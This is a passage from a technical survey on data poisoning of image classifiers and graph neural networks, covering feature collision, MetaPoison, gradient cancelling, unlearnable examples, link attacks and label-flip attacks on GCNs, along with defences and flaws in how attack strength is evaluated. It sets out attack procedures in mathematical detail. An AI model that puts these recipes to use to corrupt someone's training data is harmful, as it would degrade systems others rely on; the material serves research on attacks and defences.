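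If the victim can change the extractor, it can replace the $-2$ with zero. The poison's features then become $(1,2)$, and the old weights $w=(1,0)$ give it the right score. The boundary doesn't move, and the target is still classified as an airplane. Rotating the boundary would fit the training data equally well, so the example doesn't show which a real network would do.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this with a small image network on CIFAR-10, starting from trained weights and retraining all the layers for 10 passes through the poisoned data. Adding a single poison hardly moved the decision boundary. Instead, the early layers changed so that the poison's features returned to the frog region, while the target stayed among the airplanes. The collision had exploited a flaw in the extractor, and training on the poison corrected it.

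The attack needed two additions to keep the poison and the target together. First, it overlaid each base image with a copy of the target at 30% opacity before computing the collision. This *watermark* gives the poison some of the target's real visual features, which are harder for the network to separate from the target. Second, it used about 50 poisons, each made from a different base image. With 50 poisons, or 0.1% of the training set, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. For airplanes and frogs, it succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen targets and on 70% of the airplanes that the clean network had classified with the least confidence.

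Even in the successful attacks, the last layer's boundary moved by only fractions of a degree. Instead, the features of the target and the poisons moved into the region of the base class. Comparing only the last layers before and after a successful attack would therefore show almost no change.

The researchers also removed the attack's components one at a time for a single target. The attack failed without the watermark, without the collision, and when all 50 poisons were made from the same frog image. Training on many altered copies of one image is close to *adversarial training*, a standard way to make a network resist small changes, so the network may have learned to ignore the alterations.

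The watermark weakens the claim that the labels are correct. A person would still call the image a frog, but nearly a third of each pixel's value comes from an airplane. In effect, the attacker is again using part of the mislabelled target, which the collision was supposed to replace.

### Training from scratch

The CIFAR-10 experiment still favoured the attacker, because the victim started from the same weights the attacker used to compute the collision. A victim who trains from random weights learns a new feature extractor, which may give the poison and the target quite different features.

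Huang and colleagues tested such victims in MetaPoison, whose attack simulates short stretches of training on many surrogates. When the goal was to have a bird classified as a dog, feature collision never succeeded against networks trained from scratch, at any budget they tried. MetaPoison's poisons succeeded 72% of the time against the network design ResNet20 when the attacker altered 1% of the training images, a figure based on 60 trained networks. Two of the researchers had also worked on *Poison Frogs!*, so unfamiliarity with feature collision doesn't explain its failure.

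MetaPoison also did better in the setting for which Shafahi and colleagues had designed their watermark, where the victim retrains a network from known weights. It reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images and needed no watermark. In feature space, its poisons didn't collide with the target or even lie among images of the target's class, yet retraining still moved the target across the decision boundary. An attack therefore doesn't need to match the target's features to misdirect a network that can change all its layers.

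Later attacks kept the basic idea of feature collision but made it less fragile. In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) craft several poisons whose *average* features lie close to the target's. A linear layer's score at the average of several points equals the average of their scores, so if the victim classifies all the poisons as frogs, it must also classify a target at their centre as a frog, even if no single poison collides with it. Aghakhani and colleagues report a success rate 26.75% higher than the best earlier attack's when the victim retrained the whole network from pretrained weights.

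Recent tests still choose the attack according to whether the victim freezes or retrains the extractor. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests feature collision only against frozen extractors. It tests gradient matching, which aligns the poisons' gradients with the one the attacker wants, only against networks trained from scratch. With a 1% budget, gradient matching succeeded 78.94% of the time on CIFAR-10 airplanes. Retraining from scratch therefore defeats simple collisions but offers little protection against targeted attacks in general.

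According to *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, the effect of a feature collision gradually wears off if the victim later trains the whole network on new clean data. A frozen extractor can also help a defender. Han and colleagues train one on a separate image collection and use it to compare suspect training images with a few that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, against feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching, the method found at least 480 of the 500 poisons in every setting and kept the attacks' success rate at or below 5%.

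### Lowering overall accuracy through a frozen extractor

An indiscriminate attacker needs to damage the last layer as a whole. A frozen extractor makes the first half of that job easy and the second half hard. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) separated the two halves. Its team includes everyone who developed the total-gradient attack.

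Their method, *gradient cancelling*, starts from damaged last-layer weights $\hat w$ that classify badly. The attacker then looks for a set of poisons $\nu$ whose gradient cancels that of the clean training set $\mu$ at those weights:

$$\nabla_w L(\mu;\hat w) + \nabla_w L(\nu;\hat w) = 0.$$

When the victim retrains only the last layer with a convex loss, any point with zero gradient is a minimum, so training should settle at the damaged weights or at an equally good fit. Retraining the whole network may end elsewhere, even if the gradient at the damaged weights is zero.

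The researchers tested two extractors, both trained without labels by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar features to altered versions of the same image. One had learned from CIFAR-10 itself and the other from ImageNet. The last layer then learned to classify CIFAR-10 images, with poisons equal to 3% of the training set. The victims lost this much accuracy, in percentage points:

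| What the attacker adds | CIFAR-10 extractor | ImageNet extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned features, inserted directly | 36.6 | 43.0 |
| Images with no limit on their appearance | 29.5 | 39.4 |
| Images kept close to real ones | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Images matched to the poisoned features | 6.3 | 21.5 |

The last layer is therefore easy to poison. But a real attacker can't insert features directly, because the victim computes them from images. Normal-looking images with the required features proved hard to find. The unrestricted images in the second row were noise, with pixel values far outside the normal range.

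For the last row, the attacker first computes the harmful features, then uses a version of feature collision to find images that produce them. This works better than searching for images directly, but the 21.5-point loss overstates its success. About 12% of the poisons made for the ImageNet extractor had abnormally large pixel values, and removing them cut the loss to 7.2 points. Lu and colleagues conclude that victims who borrow an extractor from another dataset are more vulnerable, but in this row, at least, most of the difference comes from images that a simple check would catch.

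### Unlearnable examples

Freezing the extractor helps an attacker who uses feature collision but hinders one who uses *unlearnable examples*, which are images altered so that a network trained on them learns little that carries over to normal images. The attacker may be a data owner who wants to stop others from training on their photographs. The attacker can usually alter the whole training set, but changes each image only slightly and keeps its correct label.

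Hanxun Huang and colleagues introduced a popular version, *error-minimising noise*, in 2021. Writing $\delta$ for the noise and $\theta$ for a surrogate's weights, the attacker solves

$$\min_\theta\ \min_\delta\ \sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The attacker trains the surrogate a little, adjusts the noise to lower the loss, and repeats. The noise becomes an easy clue to the label. A victim who learns this clue gets a low training loss but does badly on clean test images, which don't contain the noise.

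A fixed-classifier attack makes the tainted data as hard as possible for an old model to fit. Error-minimising noise instead makes the data easier to fit, and the harm comes from what the victim fails to learn. Ranking such attacks by how much they raise a loss on the training data would not measure that harm.

Lu and colleagues compared three kinds of victim on CIFAR-10. The pretrained extractors are the same two as before, with ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

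| Network | How the victim trains | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after noise | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Whole network, random start | 94.77% | 19.93% | 74.84 |
| ResNet-18 | Whole network, pretrained start | 95.22% | 68.79% | 26.43 |
| ResNet-18 | Last layer only, frozen extractor | 89.71% | 82.16% | 7.55 |
| ResNet-50 | Whole network, random start | 94.42% | 18.89% | 75.53 |
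| ResNet-50 | Whole network, pretrained start | 95.09% | 66.05% | 29.04 |
| ResNet-50 | Last layer only, frozen extractor | 93.03% | 85.15% | 7.88 |

Starting from pretrained weights removed more than 60% of the damage, and freezing the extractor removed most of the rest. Compared with full retraining from pretrained weights, freezing the extractor lowered the victim's clean accuracy by 5.5 points with ResNet-18 and 2.1 points with ResNet-50, but left it far more accurate after the attack. Error-minimising noise applied to every training image did only slightly more damage to the frozen ResNet-18 than the matched images did with a budget of 3%.

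The random-start results come from the 2021 paper, so the comparison mixes experiments from two groups, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it. The gap also isn't due to the attacker preparing for the wrong victim, because in the frozen case the researchers computed the noise against the same frozen extractor the victim used.

One likely reason is that a good extractor already separates the classes. The easiest way to lower the loss on a picture of a frog may then be to push its features closer to those of other frogs. A last layer trained on these shifted features would still draw the boundary in roughly the right place. A network with random weights has no useful features to strengthen, and the noise alone can become the clue to the class.

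### Pretrained victims in 2026

Two studies from 2026 confirm that older unlearnable examples weaken against pretrained networks. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, retrained every layer of the victim and compared random starts with ImageNet starts. These are the test accuracies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where lower figures mean a stronger attack and guessing would give 10%:

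| Noise | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 16.4% | 61.8% |
| Robust error-minimising | 15.2% | 74.5% |
| Transferable | 10.7% | 82.7% |
| Linearly separable | 13.5% | 54.2% |
| Game-based | 13.3% | 23.2% |
| BAIT (their own) | 10.2% | 14.4% |

The pretrained network reached 84.1% without any noise, so the "transferable" noise had almost no effect on it, despite being the second strongest against networks trained from scratch. A ranking of attacks on networks trained from scratch can therefore be useless for predicting their effect on a pretrained victim. When the researchers replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, one after another, test accuracy fell steadily, which is good evidence that the pretrained weights themselves provide the resistance.

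The attack's effect also depends on which layers the victim freezes. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, froze different subsets of a pretrained ResNet-18's four main blocks and retrained the rest. With noise generated by a fixed recursive rule, test accuracy was 13.9% after training from scratch, 79.3% when the victim froze the first two blocks, and 12.4% when the victim froze the last two. For error-minimising noise, the corresponding figures were 18.5%, 64.9% and 43.2%.

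Their explanation is that the early layers act as a filter. For a small change $\delta$ in the pixels, the features change by approximately

$$\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x) \approx \nabla_x\phi(x)\,\delta.$$

Layers trained on natural photographs respond mostly to broad shapes and smooth changes in brightness, while much of the noise is fine detail. The product on the right is therefore small, and little of the noise reaches the later layers. With the first blocks frozen, the early features of clean and altered images had a cosine similarity above 0.98, where 1 means they point in the same direction. If the victim retrains the early layers, those layers can learn to amplify the noise.

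Some small pixel changes can get through this filter, since feature collision couldn't work otherwise. The attacker computes a collision specifically to get through one known extractor, and needs it to work for only one target.

Attackers can adapt unlearnable examples to pretrained victims, but using a pretrained surrogate isn't enough. When Li and colleagues recomputed error-minimising noise with one, the victim's accuracy fell only from 61.8% to 59.8%. BAIT changes the objective as well. It first trains the surrogate briefly on noisy images with their correct labels, then adjusts the noise so that adding the "airplane" noise to a frog makes the surrogate classify it as an airplane. The noise has to override what the picture shows, so exaggerating the frog's own features no longer helps.

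BAIT's noise, computed on an ImageNet-trained surrogate, also worked when the victim had pretrained on other data. It reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 20.6% for a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and to 9.8% for one pretrained on photographs of house numbers. But Li and colleagues let their victims retrain every layer, so these results don't directly measure BAIT's effect on a frozen extractor.

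Wang and colleagues tested partly frozen victims, with noise computed on a surrogate that used the same pretrained weights. When the victim froze its first two blocks, a surrogate that froze the same blocks gave a weaker attack than one that froze only the first. Noise from the matching surrogate left the victim with 48.1% accuracy, whereas noise from the other reduced it to 28.2%.

The advantage shrank when the victim started from different weights. Accuracy rose to 45% or more for networks pretrained on another dataset or with another version of the ImageNet weights. The researchers also propose a method that makes the noise resemble natural images in the early layers, and they report that it still works when the victim freezes those layers. A pretrained extractor therefore protects well against noise designed for networks trained from scratch, but much less against an attacker who expects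 the victim to use one.

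## Graph networks: fixed weights, retrained weights and a tuned victim

In the image experiments, changing one training picture had no effect on a frozen network's predictions for other pictures. In *node classification*, the examples are linked. In the citation network Cora-ML, for instance, the 2,810 nodes are papers and the links are citations. A *graph neural network* sorts the papers into seven subject areas, usually after training on the labels of 140 of them. The test papers are in the graph during training, but their labels are hidden.

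The most common design is the graph convolutional network (GCN). With two layers, it computes the class probabilities

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W_1)\,W_2\big).$$

$X$ holds the features of every node, such as the words in each paper. The matrix $\hat A$ encodes the links, and multiplying by it replaces each node's numbers with a weighted average over the node and its neighbours. Training adjusts only the weights $W_1$ and $W_2$. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and softmax turns the final scores into probabilities.

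This formula includes the links but not the labels. Suppose a simpler frozen network scores a paper by averaging one feature over the paper and its neighbours. If a paper and its only neighbour both have the value 1, the paper's score is 1. If the attacker links it to a paper with the value $-5$, the score becomes $(1+1-5)/3 = -1$, and the predicted class changes immediately. Relabelling the neighbour would leave the score at 1 until the victim retrained.

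An attacker who changes links can seriously degrade a graph network with fixed weights, and can also poison a retrained network if the victim trains it on the altered graph. Link attacks are useful for comparing the two kinds of victim because their effect can be measured on both.

### One attack for fixed weights, another for retrained weights

Xu and colleagues state the two problems separately. Let $s$ have one entry for each pair of nodes, equal to 1 if the attacker adds or removes the link between them and 0 otherwise. A graph the size of Cora-ML has nearly 4 million such pairs. One of their two measures of success at node $i$ is

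$$f_i(s,W) = \max\Big\{Z_{i,y_i} - \max_{c\ne y_i} Z_{i,c},\; -\kappa\Big\},$$

which is the lead of the correct class $y_i$ over the most likely wrong one. The attacker wants this to be low. The floor at $-\kappa$ means that the attacker gains nothing by pushing a misclassified node ever further into the wrong class. The other measure is the negative of the cross-entropy loss. For a victim with known, fixed weights $W_0$, the attacker solves

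$$\min_s\ \sum_i f_i(s,W_0),$$

and for a victim that can retrain,

$$\min_s\ \max_W\ \sum_i f_i(s,W).$$

In both cases, the number of changed links must stay within the budget. The attack on a retrainable network runs as follows:

1. Allow each link to change partially, so that the entries of $s$ can take any value from 0 to 1.
2. Hold $s$ fixed and move the weights by gradient steps that *raise* the total, as a victim adapting to the altered graph would.
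3. Hold the weights fixed and move $s$ by a gradient step that *lowers* the total.
4. Subtract the same amount from every entry of $s$, if necessary, and clip the results to the range from 0 to 1, so that the total stays within the budget. Return to step 2.
5. At the end, treat the entries of $s$ as probabilities, draw 20 random sets of complete link changes, and keep the most damaging set that fits the budget.

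The fixed-weight attack is the same procedure without step 2.

In this min-max problem, unlike the bilevel problem, both sides act on the same total, so the simulated victim adjusts its weights to protect the nodes under attack. A real victim can't do this for the test nodes because it doesn't have their labels. If the attacker could solve the min-max problem exactly, its value would be a cautious estimate, because a victim that trains in the ordinary way could do no better on the same nodes and the same measure.

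The shortcut also works only for attacks on links. If an attacker who flips labels used the same formula with the true labels, the simulated victim would fit them and no flip would have any effect. With the poisoned labels, the formula would measure only the victim's training loss after the attack, so the attacker would still have to deal with the bilevel problem.

Xu and colleagues tested the attacks on the citation networks Cora and Citeseer, with 140 and 120 labelled nodes, and changed up to 5% as many links as the graph contained. They included Meta-Self, a 2019 attack that differentiates through training, and a greedy version of it that leaves out the retraining. These are the shares of test nodes misclassified, using the cross-entropy versions of their own attacks:

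| Attack | Cora, fixed weights | Cora, retrained | Citeseer, fixed weights | Citeseer, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | – | 28.9% | – |
| Greedy, no retraining | 25.2% | – | 34.6% | – |
| Meta-Self | 22.7% | 29.6% | 31.2% | 39.7% |
| Fixed-weight gradient attack | 28.0% | – | 36.0% | – |
| Min-max attack | 26.4% | 30.8% | 34.1% | 37.5% |

On frozen networks, the attacks that ignore retraining did more damage than their counterparts that plan for it. Someone who tested only frozen networks would therefore rank Meta-Self below its own simplified version. But Meta-Self did much more damage to the retrained networks than to the frozen ones, and on Citeseer it beat the min-max attack. Planning for retraining seems to make an attack somewhat less effective against a victim that doesn't retrain.

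Xu and colleagues didn't report how the greedy and fixed-weight attacks performed after retraining, so those cells in the table are empty. These are the most important results for evaluating a fixed-classifier attack, because they would show how much of the damage survives retraining. The retrained figures that the table does include are uncertain, because they come from the weights produced by the alternating procedure. Xu and colleagues warn that the comparison is "not quite fair" because those weights may be poorly trained, so some of the extra errors could be due to bad training instead of the altered links. Training a new network to completion on each final graph would have distinguished between these causes.

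### Leaving a margin for retraining

An earlier link attack, Nettack, did use separate models to choose the changes and to measure their effect. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann introduced it in 2018 to make a graph network misclassify a single chosen node. According to Xu and colleagues, the attacker uses a *static* surrogate to choose changes to links and node features, and the researchers then train a classifier on the altered data to test the attack. The surrogate is a GCN without its nonlinear step. Small changes were enough to cause the intended mistakes, so a frozen model can be good enough for choosing changes when the target is one node.

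A simple precaution against retraining is to push the target node well past the frozen model's decision boundary. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, instead look for the fewest link changes that make a network misclassify a given node. Their method, MiBTack, raises its budget of link changes when the attack fails and lowers it when the attack succeeds, so the node ends up just past the boundary. On Cora, MiBTack needed 330 link changes for 250 target nodes, about 1.3 per node, and the frozen GCN misclassified all 250 nodes.

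Such an attack may fail if retraining moves the boundary even slightly. Zhang and colleagues therefore required the wrong class to lead by a set amount, up to 0.2, before the search could stop. They retrained the victims on the altered graphs and found that accuracy on the targets was close to zero and fell as the required lead grew. A larger lead also took more link changes. An attacker can thus use part of the link-change budget to allow for some uncertainty about retraining, without simulating it.

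The precaution was designed for a victim that retrains the same kind of network. When Zhang and colleagues applied attacks computed on an ordinary GCN to a defended one that removes links between dissimilar nodes, accuracy on the Cora targets rose from zero to about 70%. When they restricted the search to links that the defence would keep, accuracy fell back sharply, and the attack needed only slightly more changes.

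### Six faults in tests of label attacks

Label flips can only work through retraining, so one might expect researchers to have measured their effect on graph networks properly. Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, found that earlier studies did train a victim on the tainted labels, but not the way a sensible victim would train. They identify six faults, which distort the results in different directions:

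| Fault in earlier tests | Effect on the attack's apparent strength |
|---|---|
| Validation set much larger than the training set | Probably weaker |
| No standard deviations across data splits | Either direction |
| Tests only on undefended networks | Stronger |
| Equal numbers of labelled nodes from each class | Stronger |
| Default training settings, not tuned | Stronger |
| Correct labels in the validation set | Weaker |

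The victim uses a *validation set* to choose training settings and decide when to stop. In the usual Cora-ML test, the validation set had 500 labelled nodes and the training set had 140. A real victim with 640 labels would use more for training. Lingam and colleagues suggest that a large, clean validation set helps the victim avoid overfitting the false labels, so it probably makes the attack look weaker. They use training and validation sets of equal size.

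The accuracy of graph networks with so few labels depends heavily on which nodes are labeled, so a single average isn't enough to tell whether one attack is better than another. In a test with the old settings, an attack called LafAK left a GCN with 66.4% accuracy after flipping 5% of the labels and 67.3% after flipping 10%. The higher accuracy at the larger budget may well be chance, since the standard deviations were 2.3 and 3.7 points.

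The choice of labelled nodes undermined the published results more than any other fault. Earlier studies took the same number from each class, although two or three classes dominate each graph. LafAK and another attack flip labels between the two most common classes, which equal sampling under-represents in the training set. Under these settings, with a 20% budget, both attacks flipped every available label in those classes and became identical. Choosing the labelled nodes at random gives common classes more correct labels to outweigh the false ones. This change alone reduced the damage from optimised attacks by up to 17 points, but had much less effect on random flips.

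Tuning made the next largest difference on average. The default settings of a graph network suit clean labels but may not suit tainted ones. Lingam and colleagues let the victim try 20 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of regularisation. Higher learning rates tended to help the victim recover. At budgets of 5% and 15%, a 2022 attack that had been described as the strongest did no more damage than random label flips once the victim was tuned. On Cora-ML, one combination took about 16 seconds to test on an old graphics processor, so all 20 would take under six minutes.

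The remaining fault, which favoured the victim, was that earlier studies poisoned the training labels but kept the validation labels correct. A victim who knew which labels were correct could train on those alone. Lingam and colleagues trained a GCN on only a clean validation set, with 20 labels per class, and it reached 85.3% accuracy on Cora-ML. In their corrected test, the attacker therefore poisons the whole labelled set before the victim splits it into training and validation sets, and they average the results over ten splits. Every attack they compared became stronger when the validation labels were poisoned too.

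Lingam and colleagues report that once the tests were corrected, LafAK reduced accuracy on Cora-ML by about 9 points less than before, averaged across several networks. This is a net figure, because some of the faults had exaggerated the attack and others had understated it. A researcher who fixed only the class balance and the tuning could find a larger difference, while one who fixed only the validation labels would conclude that earlier studies had underestimated the attack.

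The drop also differs between attacks. Here is a GCN's test accuracy on Cora-ML after three attacks, where lower figures mean a stronger attack. The linear and meta-gradient attacks are by Lingam and colleagues:

| Attack | Test | 5% flipped | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LafAK | old | 66.4% | 67.3% | 58.9% | 55.9% |
| LafAK | corrected | 76.4% | 74.0% | 67.5% | 63.5% |
| Linear surrogate, two classes | old | 66.8% | 60.8% | 53.9% | 49.1% |
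| Linear surrogate, two classes | corrected | 76.6% | 69.5% | 59.8% | 55.6% |
| Meta-gradient | old | 61.8% | 59.5% | 58.3% | 50.3% |
| Meta-gradient | corrected | 79.8% | 73.4% | 65.8% | 61.6% |

With 5% of the labels flipped, the meta-gradient attack was the strongest of the three in the old test and the weakest in the corrected one. Averaged over the four budgets, the corrections raised accuracy under the meta-gradient attack by 12.7 points, compared with 8.2 under LafAK and 7.7 under the linear surrogate.

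### One flip on a tiny graph

Despite these results, label flips can still harm a well-trained graph network. Lingam and colleagues took a subgraph of Cora-ML with 93 nodes and three classes, using 19 nodes for training, 19 for validation and 55 for testing. They tried every possible single label flip. The worst flip lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.27% to 64.36%, averaged over ten splits.

One flip out of 19 training labels is already a budget of about 5%, and the 17-point loss corresponds to about nine test nodes. The search also picks the worst flip for those particular test nodes, and an ordinary attacker couldn't identify that flip so exactly. Still, a network that averages over neighbours can spread the effect of one false label widely. Sabanayagam and colleagues found, in an exact calculation for very wide networks, that one flip could cut a GCN's accuracy by 50% on the Karate Club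 graph, a small social network.

### A surrogate that retrains in one multiplication

Trying every flip isn't practical on the full graph, so Lingam and colleagues replace the GCN with a simpler surrogate. Removing the ReLU step lets them combine the two weight matrices into one. The graph then enters only through the averaged features $\hat X = \hat A^2 X$, which the attacker computes once. They also replace the cross-entropy loss with squared loss and a penalty. Write $\hat X_l$ for the averaged features of the labelled nodes, $\hat X_u$ for those of the test nodes, and $H$ for the possibly tainted labels, with one column per class. The retrained surrogate's predictions on the test nodes are

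$$\hat Y_u = \underbrace{\hat X_u\big(\hat X_l^\top \hat X_l+\lambda I\big)^{-1}\hat X_l^\top}_{Q}\,H.$$

This is the weighted sum of labels from the discussion of least squares, with $Q$ holding the influence of each labelled node on each test node. Retraining the surrogate on new labels takes one matrix multiplication. The attacker wants to minimise the total score that the surrogate gives to the correct classes of the test nodes. If flipping the label of node $l$ means replacing class $a$ with class $b$, it changes this total by

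$$c_l = \sum_{i\,:\,y_i=b} Q_{il} \;-\; \sum_{i\,:\,y_i=a} Q_{il}.$$

The flip lowers the scores of test nodes whose true class is $a$ and raises those of test nodes whose true class is $b$, in proportion to node $l$'s influence on each. Since $c_l$ doesn't depend on any other flip, the attacker can sort the list and choose the flips with the most negative values. This takes as little effort as a fixed-classifier attack, but the values are computed for a retrained model.

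For least squares, flipping the largest frozen margins maximises the total margin lost at the *training* points. The linear surrogate attack makes almost the same calculation, but it sums the losses at the *test* nodes and can also choose which wrong label to assign. Lingam and colleagues prove that an ordinary linear-programming solver finds the best set of flips for the surrogate, with no partial flips that need rounding.

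The attack still optimises the total margin across test nodes, not the number of mistakes. Suppose one flip lowers the margins of two test nodes from 0.9 to 0.1, and another lowers the margin of a single node from 0.3 to −0.2. The attack selects the first flip because it reduces the total margin by 1.6 rather than 0.5, even though only the second causes an error. Lingam and colleagues also describe a version that takes each node's predicted class into account, but its extra binary variables make it harder to apply to large graphs.

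LafAK uses nearly the same surrogate and also has a formula for the retrained weights. But it approximates the attacker's side of the problem with smooth functions and searches by gradient descent, whereas the new attack solves its linear version of the problem exactly. In the corrected tests on Cora-ML, the new attack left the victim 4.5 to 8 points less accurate than LafAK did at flip budgets of 10% to 20%. At 5%, the two attacks were about equal.

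The attack also works on larger graphs. On a network of about 169,000 papers with 40 classes, flipping 5% of the labels reduced accuracy to 48.2%, compared with 66.9% for random flips. The attack doesn't require the test labels, which a real attacker wouldn't normally have. Using a clean model's predictions instead made almost no difference. At a 15% budget, an attacker who knew all the labels but guessed the links, by connecting nodes with similar features, left the victim with 67.8% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for an attacker who knew the real links.

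### Why simulating the real network worked less well

The meta-gradient attack makes fewer simplifications. The attacker unrolls 15 training passes of the actual GCN, with its ReLU step and cross-entropy loss, to decide which labels to flip. Other researchers had found that adapting attacks on links and features to the real network worked much better than using a surrogate, but Lingam and colleagues found that the surrogate worked better on average for label flips.

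They give two explanations. First, the linear attack finds the best flips for its surrogate, while the meta-gradient attack has to search among discrete flips with approximate gradients and may miss good ones. The linear attack can therefore do better even though it solves a simplified problem. Second, the meta-gradient attack carries over less well to a tuned victim. It simulates the right kind of network, but only for a short time and with one untuned group of settings, whereas the victim's settings are tuned and its training can last up to 1,000 passes.

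The comparison wasn't entirely even, because Lingam and colleagues tuned the surrogate's penalty $\lambda$ to work well across several splits of the data but left the meta-gradient attack's settings fixed. They lacked the computing power to tune those settings, and they say that tuning could have made the attack stronger. The results show that a linear surrogate can beat a brief simulation of the real network, but not that it would beat a longer or better-tuned one.

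### Overfitting to the victim

In the corrected tests, restricting the attacker to two classes increased the damage on average, which is the clearest sign that an attack can fit its simulated victim too closely. The *two-class* version of each attack can only swap labels between two classes, usually the most common ones, while the *multi-class* version can give any node any wrong label. Every two-class attack is also a permitted multi-class attack, so an attacker who could solve the bilevel problem exactly would do at least as much damage with the multi-class version.

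Lingam and colleagues tested two explanations on Cora-ML, using the linear surrogate attack. They first trained the victim with squared loss, as the surrogate assumes, and then with cross-entropy, as a real victim would. The middle columns show how many points of accuracy the victim gained from the switch. The last two columns come from a separate test and show the accuracy of an untuned GCN after each attack:

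| Labels flipped | Gain from switching loss, two-class | Gain from switching loss, multi-class | Untuned accuracy, two-class | Untuned accuracy, multi-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.02 | 1.79 | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| 10% | 1.55 | 3.76 | 70.4% | 67.0% |
| 15% | 0.69 | 6.01 | 65.5% | 59.1% |
| 20% | −0.82 | 8.36 | 60.1% | 54.8% |
| 30% | −2.18 | 9.88 | 45.8% | 47.8% |

Switching to cross-entropy undid more of the multi-class attack's damage as the budget grew, reaching almost 10 points at the largest budget. The switch made little consistent difference to the two-class attack. Some of the multi-class flips must therefore have worked because of how squared loss responds to them, which is not how the real victim responds.

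Tuning the victim's training settings also changed which attack was stronger. With up to 20% of the labels flipped, the multi-class attack was stronger against an untuned GCN, by more than 6 points at a 15% budget. After tuning, the two-class attack was stronger. Lingam and colleagues call this *adversarial overfitting*. The attacker fits the flips to one model of the victim, much as a classifier fits its training data, and the multi-class attacker has many more ways to fit details that the final victim doesn't share. Restricting the flips to two classes acts like regularisation.

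Tuning doesn't always protect the victim. The two-class attack left a tuned GCN with 59.8% accuracy at a 15% budget and 55.6% at 20%, both lower than the untuned figures in the table. If the experiments were otherwise alike, tuning lowered the victim's accuracy at these budgets. This can happen because the victim tunes on validation labels that are also poisoned, and may choose settings that fit the false labels well.

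There is also a more basic reason to concentrate the flips. Suppose the attacker flips a share $\epsilon$ of the labels at random and spreads them evenly over $s$ wrong classes. The correct label stays the most common one for each kind of node as long as

$$1-\epsilon > \frac{\epsilon}{s}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \epsilon < \frac{s}{s+1}.$$

Using a theory of label noise, Lingam and colleagues argue that random flips do the most harm to an ideal classifier when every class has a single wrong class to flip to. The attacker then needs to flip half the labels to remove the correct label's lead, compared with six-sevenths when there are six wrong classes, as on Cora-ML. Lingam and colleagues don't extend the result to optimised flips.

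Their experiment on a citation network with 70 classes suggests the same for optimised flips. They sorted the classes by size, paired adjacent classes and allowed flips only within each pair. Flipping 30% of the labels this way reduced accuracy to 27.9%, compared with 33.3% when each flip used a clean model's most probable wrong label and 40.9% when the wrong label was random.

### Further tests in 2026

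Later results suggest that the advantage of two-class flips depends on the data. Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, applied two of Lingam and colleagues' attacks to an undefended GCN. The two-class attack uses a surrogate based on a very wide GCN. These are the accuracies after each attack:

| Dataset | Clean | Two-class, 20% | Multi-class, 20% | Two-class, 30% | Multi-class, 30% |
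|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.7% | 53.8% | 49.3% | 46.3% | 35.6% |
| Citeseer | 74.1% | 36.8% | 61.7% | 33.2% | 41.0% |
| Pubmed | 79.4% | 48.2% | 60.2% | 35.2% | 49.9% |

The two-class attack was much stronger on Citeseer and Pubmed, but the multi-class attack was clearly stronger on Cora-ML, the graph Lingam and colleagues had used to explain why it should be weaker. The attacks may also use different surrogates, so the restriction to two classes may not explain the whole gap. An evaluator who tested only one of the attacks would misjudge how vulnerable some of these networks are.

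Bissessur and colleagues mainly study a defence, CoLAT, which simulates label flips while the victim trains. A separate network searches for labelled nodes whose labels fit badly with their neighbours' labels. CoLAT changes each of these labels to the one to which the current classifier assigns the lowest probability, trains the classifier briefly on the changed labels, and repeats. With 30% of the labels flipped on Cora-ML, CoLAT raised accuracy from 35.6% to 67.4% against the multi-class attack and from 46.3% to 53.4% against the two-class attack.

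Most of the gain against the multi-class attack depended on the separate network. The gain fell from about 31 points to about 5 when the researchers instead chose nodes by using the classifier's own outputs to estimate roughly how much each node contributed to its loss. They argue that a high loss may only mean that a node is hard to classify, and that the ranking shifts whenever the classifier's weights change. These are known weaknesses of the frozen score, and they affect a defender who simulates an attack as well as the attacker.

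One of their examples also shows that the number of false labels can be a poor measure of the damage. The multi-class attack had flipped 28 labels on Cora-ML. CoLAT restored ten of them and flipped 13 correct labels, which brought the total to 31 false labels, but test accuracy rose by 12 points.

CoLAT works best when linked nodes usually belong to the same class. On a graph of actors where they usually don't, it raised accuracy from 20.0% to only 24.4% against the multi-class attack with 10% of the labels flipped. The attacks in these tests were also designed without CoLAT in mind. An earlier defence, RTGNN, reportedly worked well with up to 40% of labels wrong, but Lingam and colleagues found that their attacks severely damaged its performance with only 10% flipped. CoLAT's results could likewise change against an attacker who simulates a victim that uses it.

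## How attack strength is measured and misjudged

In other poisoning experiments, just as in the graph tests, the measured strength of an attack depends on what the researchers counted as damage, which victim they trained and how many times, what they compared the results with, and how much of the data the attacker could change.

### What counts as a success

The obvious measure of an indiscriminate attack is the retrained effect. For a targeted attack, researchers usually report a success rate. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, a 2025 paper by Xu and colleagues revised in September 2026, counts an attempt as successful only if the retrained network gives the target the exact label the attacker wanted. If the attacker wants an airplane classified as a frog and the network classifies it as a bird, the attempt fails.

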